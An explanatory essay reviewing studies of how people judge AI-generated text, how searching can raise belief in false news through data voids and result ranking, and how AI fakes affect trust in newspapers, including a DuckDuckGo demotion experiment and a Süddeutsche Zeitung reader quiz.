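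People can also learn to recognise AI text from feedback. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech readers pairs of short texts, one human and one by GPT-4o. Readers who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Without feedback, readers made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. They also tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, and their odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when it was. Searchers rarely get such feedback about who wrote a page.

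*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked participants separately whether a news fragment was AI-written and whether it was fake, and found no reliable difference between human and AI text on either question. Asking the questions separately is useful, but the evidence is weak because about 98% of the fragments were AI-written, which leaves perhaps 50 judgments of human text out of 2,318. That total is also too low for 1,054 participants who supposedly judged at least five fragments each.

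### Plausible pages about strangers

People can fail to notice that AI wrote a text and still notice that it is false. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarizes an experiment by Spitale and coauthors in which 697 people could not tell tweets by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from tweets by real users. Yet they recognized false tweets almost as well when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89) as when people had (0.92). An AI-written result claiming that Covid is a hoax would probably have failed to convince people in the Cornell experiments too.

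*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of how audiences judge AI-written news and found that they did not consistently consider it less credible or trustworthy. Most comparisons showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to journalists. Many of these studies told readers that AI was involved, which AI-generated pages seldom do.

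Whole websites can also be convincing. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports on a study led by the political scientist Kevin DeLuca, in which 46% of participants preferred algorithmically generated local news sites to real ones. Among those who first read a tip sheet on spotting credible sources, 41% still did, although they had used the tips. These preferences don't necessarily show trust, since the generated sites may have appealed to people partly because they carried fewer intrusive advertisements.

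The Cornell participants rejected claims they already had reason to think were false. Someone looking up an unfamiliar surgeon usually has no such knowledge, and a generated profile that praises the surgeon's charity work may be entirely true. None of these experiments asked people to judge a stranger from a results page.

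## The New York University experiments: searching to check a false story

In 2021 the US Surgeon General's office advised people to check health claims by typing them into a search engine, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, most of whom worked at New York University, tested this kind of advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). In all five, people who searched online to check a false news story became more likely to believe it. They searched the live web, unlike the Cornell participants.

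### The day's most popular stories

Each day of the first experiment, the researchers took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of news sites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, and low-quality sites that were liberal, conservative or neither. Participants read three of the five articles within 48 hours of publication. They rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as something they could not determine. The researchers told one group to look for evidence from another source before rating the claims.

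Fact-checking organizations often take days or weeks to publish a verdict. The researchers therefore hired six professional fact-checkers from leading news organizations, at $10 an article, to judge the same stories while they were still new. They classified each story as true or false according to the fact-checkers' most common verdict.

The first experiment recruited 3,006 Americans and included 13 false or misleading stories. Searching raised the share of "true" ratings for these stories by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to about 36%, a relative increase of 19%.

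| | Dates | Method | Ratings of false stories | Increase in "true" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 to January 2020 | One group searched, another did not | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | November 2019 to February 2020 | Same people rated a story before and after searching | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | March to April 2020 | As in 2, with the same stories three to five months later | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
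| 4 | May to June 2020 | As in 2, with new stories about Covid-19 | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | July to November 2021 | As in 1, with software recording Google results | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. Nobody answered twice without searching, so being asked twice may have caused some of these changes. Experiments 1 and 5 avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and they found the same effect.

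Searching also made people believe true stories more. In experiment 1, the share of "true" ratings for true stories rose by 7.2 points, slightly more than for false ones, so searchers were readier to call a story true but no worse at telling the two apart. The same happened in experiment 5, where the increases were 15 points for true stories and 10.7 for false ones. Search had a worse effect in the before-and-after experiments, where belief in true stories rose by only 2 to 5 points, compared with about 7 for false stories.

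### Objections to the experiments

The fact-checkers often disagreed. They scored 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching had a weaker effect on the stories they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the stories whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker switched their verdict, belief still rose, but in two of the four experiments they rechecked the increase was no longer statistically significant. Joel Breakstone, who develops digital literacy courses at Stanford, told Scientific American that some of the findings may reflect confusing stories more than bad search results. This is a serious objection, although people also have the most reason to look up confusing stories.

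Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that not all participants could choose whether to search. Aslett and colleagues found that people in the comparison group who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false stories, but those people may have differed from the others to begin with.

The experiment with the largest effect also had the highest dropout rate. In experiment 5, 62% of the people assigned to search left before the end, compared with 20% of those not assigned to search. The researchers blame their software, which took five seconds to record each results page. The people who stayed were similar in age, income and politics across the two groups, but the groups could still have differed in patience or trust.

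### What the searchers saw

The software in experiment 5 saved the top ten Google results for each search. The researchers then looked up the sites in NewsGuard's ratings, which run from 0 to 100, and counted any site below 60 as unreliable. Of the people who searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true story.

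When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, searchers were clearly more likely to believe the false story than people who had not searched. When all the links came from sites that scored above 85, searchers believed it about as often as people who had not searched. Good results therefore seem to have kept searching from increasing belief in the story, but they did not reduce it.

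This is a correlation, because people chose their own search terms. Somebody already inclined to believe a story may type different words and get different results. The ratings are also incomplete. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* and found that about 30% of the results had a NewsGuard score. A generated news site a few weeks old would probably have none.

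### Searching with the story's own words

One of the false stories had a headline about an "engineered famine" that lockdowns and vaccine mandates would supposedly cause. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" brought up an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable news organizations wrote about food shortages without using that phrase, so searches for it returned mostly pages that supported the story. A searcher who saw several of these pages could easily conclude that other reporters had confirmed the story.

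About 9% of queries were the exact headline or web address of the false article. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable link, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those links led back to the article itself. Excluding them, the figures were 57% and 18%.

But copied headlines cannot explain most of the problem. Out of 100 queries, nine would be copied headlines, and about seven of those would return an unreliable link. About 19 of the other 91 would also return one. If everyone stopped pasting headlines, roughly three-quarters of the searches with unreliable results would remain.

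Searching with just a few words from the headline may have a similar but weaker effect. Elsweiler and colleagues examined 765 queries about false stories from experiment 5. People who ended up believing a false story had used queries that shared more words with its headline. Those who rejected it had searched slightly more often, averaging 1.8 queries compared with 1.5, and later queries tended to bring up better sites.

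Getting people to search differently is harder. Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 Americans a search engine and a misleading article one to three days old, and showed most of them one of four tips, such as putting the query in their own words. No tip significantly improved the quality of the search results. Among people told to read all the search results before writing a query, 78% recognized the article as false, compared with 60% of those given no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, the researchers had not planned to test this difference, and people given any of the other three tips did worse than those given none.

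### Data voids and little-known names

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a query that has few reliable pages to return. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, directory and land-price services generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the name, so the search engines had few clicks to indicate which pages were useful. New pages about the town could have reached the first page fairly easily with a little search engine optimization.

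That page is the one that matters, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

A data void can become valuable overnight. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly linked the town, and then the gunman's name, to the far-left movement Antifa. Within hours their claim reached the first page of search results. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut it to "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders".

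The name of a little-known person, such as the invented roofer Owen Tarrow, is much like the name of a small town. Almost nobody looks him up, and no fact-checker will write about him. If only fifteen other pages mention him and a reputation firm publishes eight profiles on different sites, the firm will have written about a third of the pages a search engine can find about him.

Changing the search terms helps less with a person's name than with a news story. Someone who doubts the "engineered famine" can search for food shortages instead, but a customer checking on Tarrow has to search for his name. The customer could add "fine" or "complaint", but would need some suspicion to do so. Reporters also fill the void around a major news event, often within hours, while the void around a roofer's name may last his whole career.

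Estimates of how common data voids are depend on the queries used. Robertson and colleagues classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages in their collection as low-quality data voids. Their queries came from social media posts that told readers what to search for, so the share among ordinary searches could be quite different. One query combined the name of the site Natural News with a phrase about a "coming delta lockdown", and the same Natural News article ranked first in all three rounds.

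The last of the Aslett experiments ended in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so applying the findings to generated pages is an inference. It is plausible because low-quality sites already reused each other's stories before language models made rewording easy, and because searchers seem to take further coverage as confirmation. In experiment 5, searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites by 23 points, compared with 9 points for true stories from mainstream sites, which more people already believed. But the participants were checking political and health news, and none had to form an opinion of a stranger.

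### Why the Cornell participants did better

The two sets of findings probably differ because the tasks differed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used blatantly false results, and the accurate results around them gave participants plenty to compare them with. Aslett's participants started with a complete article that was new and often plausible enough to divide professional fact-checkers, and they had to find their own evidence. Some found mainly pages that agreed with the article.

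*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller experiment, fits this explanation. Its 104 participants rated the content of false videos about the pandemic at 2.2 for credibility before searching online and 1.9 afterwards. They had doubted the videos from the start, and searching made them doubt a little more.

In Experiment 4, which used only stories about Covid-19, searching still increased belief in the false ones, even though every news organization was reporting on the pandemic at the time. A claim two or three days old could easily be a data void despite the coverage of the pandemic as a whole.

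Search results for false stories may improve with time. When Elsweiler and colleagues ran simulated Bing searches for the false stories from experiment 5, more than two years after publication, the rated sites in the results had average scores of about 95 out of 100. They suspect that publishers had removed many false articles and that search engines had lowered the rank of others. In experiment 3, however, the effect was still present after three to five months.

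### Checking a story with an AI tool

The same New York University lab has since compared Google with the chatbot Perplexity. Kylan Rutherford, one of the researchers, describes the results in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*. In data voids, Perplexity also increased belief in false stories, but much less than Google did. Among people who used it effectively, the increase was almost zero. Rutherford gives no figures, and people who use a tool well may be better at judging stories anyway. Many Perplexity users also checked its answers on Google, so the comparison was partly between Google alone and the two tools together.

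An AI answer can point out that a claim comes only from unreliable sites, while a list of links leaves the searcher to notice this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used questions based on falsehoods spread by states and found that chatbots repeated them uncritically less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. NPR examined only what the tools produced, so its test does not show what readers would have believed.

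Web access seems to matter most for recent claims. *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese study, had people judge 140 claims with different kinds of help. For claims newer than GPT-4o's training data, people who used the model alone were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on their education. With a version that also retrieved web pages, they were right 77% to 87% of the time. For older claims, retrieval added about half as much.

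People may also trust AI answers too much. In the experiments reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people worked faster with AI search than with ordinary search and were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too heavily when it was wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fact checks by ChatGPT did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. It also cites a preliminary finding that language models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it.

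## The DuckDuckGo field experiment: what moving a result down does

The participants at Cornell and New York University knew they were in a study. In early 2023, two researchers at Princeton University instead studied people who were searching for their own reasons. They worked with DuckDuckGo, a search engine that answers nearly 100 million queries a day. For the experiment, DuckDuckGo randomly altered some of its results pages. Over twelve weeks, the researchers collected data on 463,024 pages in six languages and compared the ten countries that supplied the most pages.

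### Eleven Russian sites and nine treatments

Every results page in the experiment answered a query about Russia, Ukraine or the war, and had at least one link to one of eleven sites under the Russian government's editorial control, such as RT and Sputnik. The researchers counted every link to these sites as misinformation without checking the articles, so the count included any accurate RT reports and left out any false stories in other countries' newspapers.

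The experiment selected sites according to DuckDuckGo's own rule for demoting news sites. Under the rule, described on the help page *News Rankings*, DuckDuckGo demotes a site only if at least three independent organizations have found its journalistic standards extremely low and none has found them even somewhat robust. On another help page, DuckDuckGo says it does not evaluate the truth of any particular story.

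The experiment randomly assigned each page to a control group or one of nine treatments. Two were demotions, which moved the Russian links down by a random amount, averaging eight (presumably places) in the strong version and six in the weak one. Six showed an information panel with one of three messages, either above the links or beside them. The last added a module at the top of the page with headlines and links to relevant news stories.

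| Treatment | Pages on which people clicked a Russian site | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.84% | |
| Strong demotion | 2.90% | No significant rise in people leaving without a click |
| Weak demotion | About 4.2% | No significant rise in people leaving without a click |
| Six information panels | No significant fall | The two panels about censorship raised clicks on news by less than 0.5% |
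| News module | No significant fall | Clicks on news rose by 40% |

Strong demotion halved the clicks on Russian sites. The effect was significant in every week of the experiment and in seven of the ten countries, but not in Australia, France or Ukraine. To protect privacy, DuckDuckGo recorded nothing that identified users, so someone who searched fifty times counted as fifty separate observations. This makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are, but it could hardly produce an effect this large.

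The news module's result is less reliable. A programming error left the researchers without data on clicks in the module for about the first month, so they estimated those clicks from the later weeks. The module clearly attracted readers, but it did not draw a significant number away from the Russian sites. It sat above the links without changing their order, so a Russian site that ranked first was still the first ordinary link.

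### Why the panels did so little

All three panels quoted Wikipedia's article on the invasion. One described the refugee crisis, another the United Nations' condemnation of Russia, and the third Russia's censorship of its media. None included a notice that the page below contained links to Russian state media. People followed the panels' links to Wikipedia on at most 0.27% of pages, and many may never have read the text.

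If the ten groups were similar in size, each had about 46,000 pages, enough to detect a 10% fall in clicks on Russian sites. The panels therefore had a small effect or none. In the Cornell experiments, a warning banner slightly lowered trust in accurate results, but those participants had to scroll through the whole page and then rate what they saw.

The experiment did not test warnings attached to particular links, or warnings that cover a page until the reader dismisses them. Earlier laboratory studies found large effects for warnings that interrupt people in this way. Messages have also worked on social media. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) examined the corrections that users of X add to posts. Lin, Garro and colleagues used advertisements to remind people to think about accuracy, which reduced the sharing of misinformation in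 one trial with 33 million Facebook users and another with about 76,000 Twitter users.

Other trials have been less encouraging. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reported null results from two advertising campaigns on X that together targeted nearly a million people, some with a video about emotional manipulation and the rest with an unrelated video. In another experiment on X, muting some of the untrustworthy accounts that participants engaged with lastingly reduced their engagement with those accounts. Media literacy lessons helped participants judge sources for a while but barely changed what they engaged with. Messages can work, but changing what people see has affected what they click more reliably.

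### Odds and rank

DuckDuckGo's users made 62% of their clicks on the top three results. In a statistical model of the clicks, each step down the page cut the odds of a click by 22% on average. The drop was 21% for news sites and 26% for the Russian ones.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A result with a 50% chance of a click has odds of 1, and one with a 15% chance has odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The odds are close to the chance only when the chance is small. Cutting the odds by 21% means multiplying them by 0.79. The chance equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so a 21% cut in the odds lowers a 50% chance to about 44%. A 21% cut in the chance itself would lower it to 39.5%.

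Suppose the newspaper report about the roofer Owen Tarrow's fine is second in the results for his name and has a 15% chance of a click. Tarrow's reputation firm then gets seven more pages to rank above it, and the report drops to ninth. Its odds of a click fall from 0.176 to 0.176 × 0.79⁷, or about 0.034, which is a chance of about 3%.

| Rank of the report | Odds of a click | Chance of a click |
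|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.176 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.139 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.087 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.034 | 3% |

Of every 1,000 people who search for Tarrow, 150 would have opened the report before the campaign and about 33 would open it afterwards, even though it is still on the first page. The first three steps down account for 60% of that drop, so a firm that can only get three pages above a hostile article has still done much of what its client is paying for.

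### How far to trust the 3%

The 21% is an average from a model, and part of it probably reflects relevance rather than position. Search engines put the most relevant results first, so a result in ninth place usually gets fewer clicks partly because it fits the query less well. Tarrow's report would be as relevant in ninth place as it was in second. In the Cornell experiments, which randomized the order, each step down cut the odds by only 16%. At that rate the report would have a 5% chance, though the forced scrolling probably made the drop smaller than it would be in an ordinary search.

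The demotions on DuckDuckGo also had less effect than the model suggests. If each step down cuts the odds of a click by 26%, eight steps should leave about 9% of the original odds, yet Russian sites kept half their clicks after strong demotion. Some searchers may have wanted a Russian source and scrolled until they found one. Demotion also seems to have left many pages unchanged, perhaps because the Russian links were already near the bottom. Only 9.3% of the pages in the click analysis had altered ranks, although two of ten equal groups would make up 20%.

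Near the top of a Google page, however, clicks fall faster than the model predicts. The European Commission studied this for a case against Google, using about 1.7 billion search queries, experiments and surveys. *Antitrust* (2017), the Commission's press release, reported that the top result received about 35% of clicks on ordinary links and that moving it to third place cut its clicks by about half. Under the model, two steps at 21% would cut them by less than 30%.

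The model also isn't suited to later results pages. It would give Tarrow's report a 2% chance in eleventh place because it ignores the page break. Moving from tenth to eleventh usually puts the report on the second page, which most people never open. The European Commission found that the first ten results together received about 95% of clicks and the eleventh about 1%. The article about Terakeet's client, the UAE's ambassador, had fallen that far by 2023.

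DuckDuckGo takes most of its ordinary links from Bing, according to its help pages, and people who choose a privacy-minded search engine may search differently from Google's users. The queries were also all about one war. People looking up a roofer have fewer pages to choose from and may be more willing to read to the bottom of the results, especially before paying for a new roof.

Results pages have also changed since 2023. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited about 1,000 Americans and used a browser extension to hide Google's AI answers from some of them. When an AI answer was at the top of the page, the first ordinary link got 12 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 23 when the extension hid the answer. The second link got 4 instead of 9. An AI answer lower on the page made no difference.

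*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the browsing records of 900 Americans. These users clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI answer and 8% of visits to pages with one. The records alone cannot show that AI answers caused the gap, but the experiment makes it likely. A report in second place may therefore lose about half its readers to an AI answer before a reputation firm does anything. The firm's own pages also gain less from a high rank.

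### The same method in other hands

A search engine can halve the readership of propaganda by moving it down the page, without deleting anything or persuading anyone. Reputation firms also rely on searchers responding to the order of results, regardless of who arranged it. A firm cannot lower a newspaper report directly, so it has to raise other pages above it.

They are also unlikely to notice. Demoting Russian sites on DuckDuckGo did not significantly increase the number of people who left without clicking, so most people who would have chosen one apparently clicked on something else. That is a good outcome when the demoted link leads to propaganda. But someone who clicks on Tarrow's charity profile instead of the report about his fine will be just as satisfied with the results page.

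DuckDuckGo at least demotes sites openly. Shortly after the invasion, its founder announced that the company was lowering the rank of sites associated with Russian disinformation, as *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) recounts. DuckDuckGo publishes its criteria, relies on outside assessors and says that it does not push sites so far down that they effectively disappear. These assurances are hard to check because it does not publish the size of each demotion. Still, an unfairly demoted publisher can cite the criteria and complain to the company, whereas a newspaper whose report has slipped to ninth place usually cannot tell that someone paid to push it down.

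Search engines can abuse demotion as well. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own shopping service at the top of results and demoting competing ones. On average, the best-placed rival appeared on the fourth page. After the demotions, certain rival sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in Britain, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. The Commission chose these examples to support its case, so they may be among the worst. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's appeal in September 2024, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) notes.

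### Clicks and beliefs

The Princeton researchers measured people's clicks but not their beliefs. Some people may have opened an RT article to see what Moscow was claiming, and others may have absorbed its headline without clicking. Halving the clicks therefore may not have halved the number of people whom Russian sites misled.

Other research suggests that rank affects attention much more than trust in a given item. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of people choosing it by about 40%, though they rarely named position as a reason. Position did not change how trustworthy, relevant or well made they thought the post was. The Cornell experiments found the same for search results.

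*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews research in which prominent viewpoints in search results shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing and particularly when they had no strong prior opinions. Most people who look up a roofer have no prior opinion of him, and those who don't open the report won't know about the fine when they choose, unless the headline mentions it.

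## A newspaper's experiment on trust in news after readers meet AI fakes

The order of search results matters less to people who skip the search and go straight to a source they trust. Learning how convincing AI fakes have become might lead more people to do that, or it might make them doubt every source. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. After a short quiz about AI-made pictures, readers trusted the news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, slightly less. But they visited its site slightly more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions.

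The newspaper supplied the browsing data, and one of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there as a data scientist. The newspaper stands to gain from a finding that fakes make people value good newspapers. As a safeguard, the team registered its plan before the experiment began. The registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists trust, browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes.

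### Three pairs of pictures

The Süddeutsche Zeitung sells about 260,000 copies a day and had 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited readers to take a quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up window to 1% of its website's visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

Each reader got one of two quizzes at random. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image. Readers had to say whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither came from AI. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both quizzes had three questions about news pictures and took about four minutes.

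Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Only about 2% of readers got all three right. The control group answered 88% of its questions correctly.

### What readers said and what they did

The survey after the quiz included a rather leading question about disinformation. It stated that "it is easy and deceptively realistic to create and spread disinformation" and asked readers how problematic they found this, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). The average answer was 5.6, so there was little room for it to rise. Readers also rated their trust in six news sources, with a top score of 3.

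For about 6,000 of the participants, the researchers could link the answers to records of what they did on the newspaper's site.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation (0 to 6) | 5.6 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung (up to 3) | 2.90 | −0.02 |
| Trust in the tabloid Bild (up to 3) | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| Visits per day, first three days | 4.69 | +0.11 |
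| Visits per day, days six to ten | 4.59 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Still subscribed after two months | 98.9% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Still subscribed after five months | 96.5% | +1.2 points |

Trust in the newspaper fell only slightly, the equivalent of one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point. Trust in each of the six sources fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of 0.1, which matches the later figures for an index that combines all six.

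The rise in visits was also small, at 2.5%, or one extra visit per reader every nine days, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 4.6%. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, reports that the effect lasted more than two weeks. That is generous, because although the average over the first two weeks was still slightly higher than in the control group, no five-day period after the fifth day showed a significant increase.

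The effect on subscriptions matters more to the newspaper. The treatment cut cancellations over five months by about a third, which Campante and colleagues value at €456,000 a year. But few people cancelled in either group, so the difference was fewer than 40 subscribers, with roughly 3,000 in each group. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

Readers trusted the newspaper less after the quiz, and the amount they said they would pay for a subscription did not change. A survey alone would have suggested that the quiz had hurt the newspaper.

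### How trust can fall while demand rises

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want to know what is true, and each news source gives them a report that may be wrong. A variance measures the size of the source's typical error, and readers want a source less when its variance is larger. AI fakes raise a source's variance by Δ, but a trustworthy newspaper can check pictures and documents before it publishes them, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

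Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and an anonymous website with a variance of 4. A reader who weights each source by its precision (one divided by the variance) gives the newspaper 80% of the weight. Fakes add 6 to the website's variance but only 1 to the newspaper's, because α is one-sixth.

| | Newspaper's variance | Website's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
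| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| After, if the newspaper can check (α = 1/6) | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| After, if it cannot (α = 1) | 7 | 10 | 59% |

In the second row, the newspaper is less reliable than it used to be, so readers are right to trust it less. They should still rely on it more, because the website's reliability has fallen faster. The third row shows that this depends on how well the newspaper checks for fakes. If its editors fell for fakes as often as everyone else, its advantage would shrink and readers would have less reason to pay for it.

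Campante told Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* excerpts the Nieman Lab article.

### Loyalty, curiosity and wounded pride

Random assignment put equally loyal readers in both groups, so loyalty alone cannot explain the difference, though the effect may still depend on it. The quiz worried light and heavy readers equally, but visits rose measurably only among heavy readers, who averaged more than eleven visits a day. Light readers visited about once every three days.

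This comparison can't show whether light readers respond less in proportion to their usual reading. For a light reader, a 2.5% increase would be about one extra visit every four months, which is too small for the experiment to detect. In absolute terms, a newspaper gains very little from light readers either way.

Campante and colleagues also tested whether readers came back because they enjoyed the quiz and wanted more. They excluded visits to the newspaper's surveys, and then everyone who had taken another survey, and got almost the same result both times. Readers did not click on more articles about AI. The extra visits did not come through social media, so people sharing the quiz there cannot explain them. Readers with little previous interest in politics read more political and economic news afterwards, while reading of sports articles did not increase. That fits a search for reliable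 information better than a search for entertainment.

Doing badly on any quiz might have had the same effect, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The AI quiz was very hard and the control quiz was easy, so the groups differed in how foolish they felt as well as in what they learned about AI. The effects on visits and subscriptions were larger among people who found their quiz hard. The model predicts this, but it would also happen if wounded pride caused the effects. The researchers found that control-group readers who struggled behaved no differently from those who did not. This check is weak because only about 7% of the control group rated their quiz 4 or higher for difficulty on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 84% of the AI-quiz group. An equally hard quiz about geography would have been a better control.

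Readers also got the quiz from the newspaper itself. Some may have stayed because they were grateful for its warning about fakes, and the same quiz from a university or a rival might not have had that effect.

The timing is also hard to explain. The extra visits faded within weeks, but the gap in subscriptions kept growing until at least the fifth month. Renewal dates could explain part of the delay, since people often cancel only when a payment is due. A lasting change of attitude is a less likely explanation, because a follow-up survey of 1,683 people from a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

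The short-term rise in visits therefore supports the model reasonably well, while the effect on subscriptions is promising but needs to be replicated. A larger trial with the same newspaper may help. Campante and colleagues (2025) registered it as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, with about 150,000 subscribers split into three groups. The first group was emailed an article, including a quiz, that taught them to spot AI-generated videos. The second was emailed a link to an unrelated article, and the third got no email. This design separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of being reminded of the newspaper. The emails went out in September and October 2025, but the registry lists no results.

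### Surveys of trust and checking

Surveys often measure trust in "the news" or "information online", but an average answer can mean little when people trust some sources far more than others. In the control group, Süddeutsche Zeitung readers gave the newspaper 2.91 out of 3 and the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF 2.80. Bild got 0.82, Instagram 0.76, TikTok 0.26 and X 0.25. The average of the six ratings is 1.3, which is not close to any of them. A fall in these readers' general trust could mean that they had lost faith in good newspapers or merely that they had seen more of TikTok.

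The sample is far from typical because nearly everyone in it pays for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the newspaper they rated highest. In the whole population, trust in the paper would presumably be much lower, and the gap between it and its rivals would be smaller.

Other experiments support the idea that a warning can affect trust in different sources differently. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found that most news coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media. In two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. By contrast, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell slightly after its quiz, perhaps because the quiz did not blame anyone in particular. Readers had learned only that they could not recognize a fake, which is a reason to doubt pictures wherever they appear.

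In a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets, 19% of all respondents said they always or often click through to original sources from search engines, 17% from social media and 4% from chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. The chatbot figure is low partly because few people use chatbots for news. Chatbot users who do click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify facts (44%) or check the source (43%).

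These are people's own estimates of their habits, and checking facts is a reason that reflects well on them. Browsing records like Pew's don't rely on memory and show how often people click, but not why. The German experiment is unusual in having both survey answers and browsing records for the same people.

### From pictures to search results

The experiment measured the effect of showing Süddeutsche Zeitung readers that AI had fooled them, which may be quite different from the effect of meeting fakes unknowingly. People using search engines rarely find out that they have been fooled. Someone who is convinced by a generated profile of a surgeon has no reason to become more careful or to look for a trusted newspaper.

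Pictures are also a special case because a newspaper can send a photographer, and readers know roughly what that involves. It is less obvious how anyone would check a page of text about a builder's charity work. A national newspaper is also unlikely to have written about the builder, so readers who want a source they trust would have to rely on a local newspaper or a trade body, if they had heard of one.

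### Honest sources without a reputation

In the model, an outlet benefits when its reporting is harder to corrupt than the alternatives, but in practice readers also have to know that it is. Consider a new local news site whose two reporters attend every council meeting and check every document. Its α may be as low as a national newspaper's, but a stranger who finds the site through Google sees only an unfamiliar name and competent prose, which any of the thousands of AI-written news sites can also offer. The stranger would sensibly guess that the site is about as reliable as the average unfamiliar one. As AI-generated sites multiply, that average falls, and the honest site loses readers without having published anything false.

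The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment did not test this directly, because all six sources in the survey were household names in Germany. But other findings are consistent with it. The Cornell participants gave accurate search results lower ratings when unfamiliar websites replaced the familiar ones. *Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment in which 897 Canadian adults watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards they called more online news false, but they were no better at telling false news from real news. Such suspicion affects honest articles as well as fake ones, and a new site lacks the kind of record that can help a famous newspaper overcome it.

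Campante and colleagues extend their model to let outlets choose how much to spend on trustworthiness, which widens the gap. The better outlets spend more, and they can charge higher prices and sell more, while less trustworthy outlets have to cut their prices. An unknown but honest outlet would have the same costs as the better outlets but could only charge the lower prices of the less trustworthy ones, at least until readers had learned to tell it apart from them.

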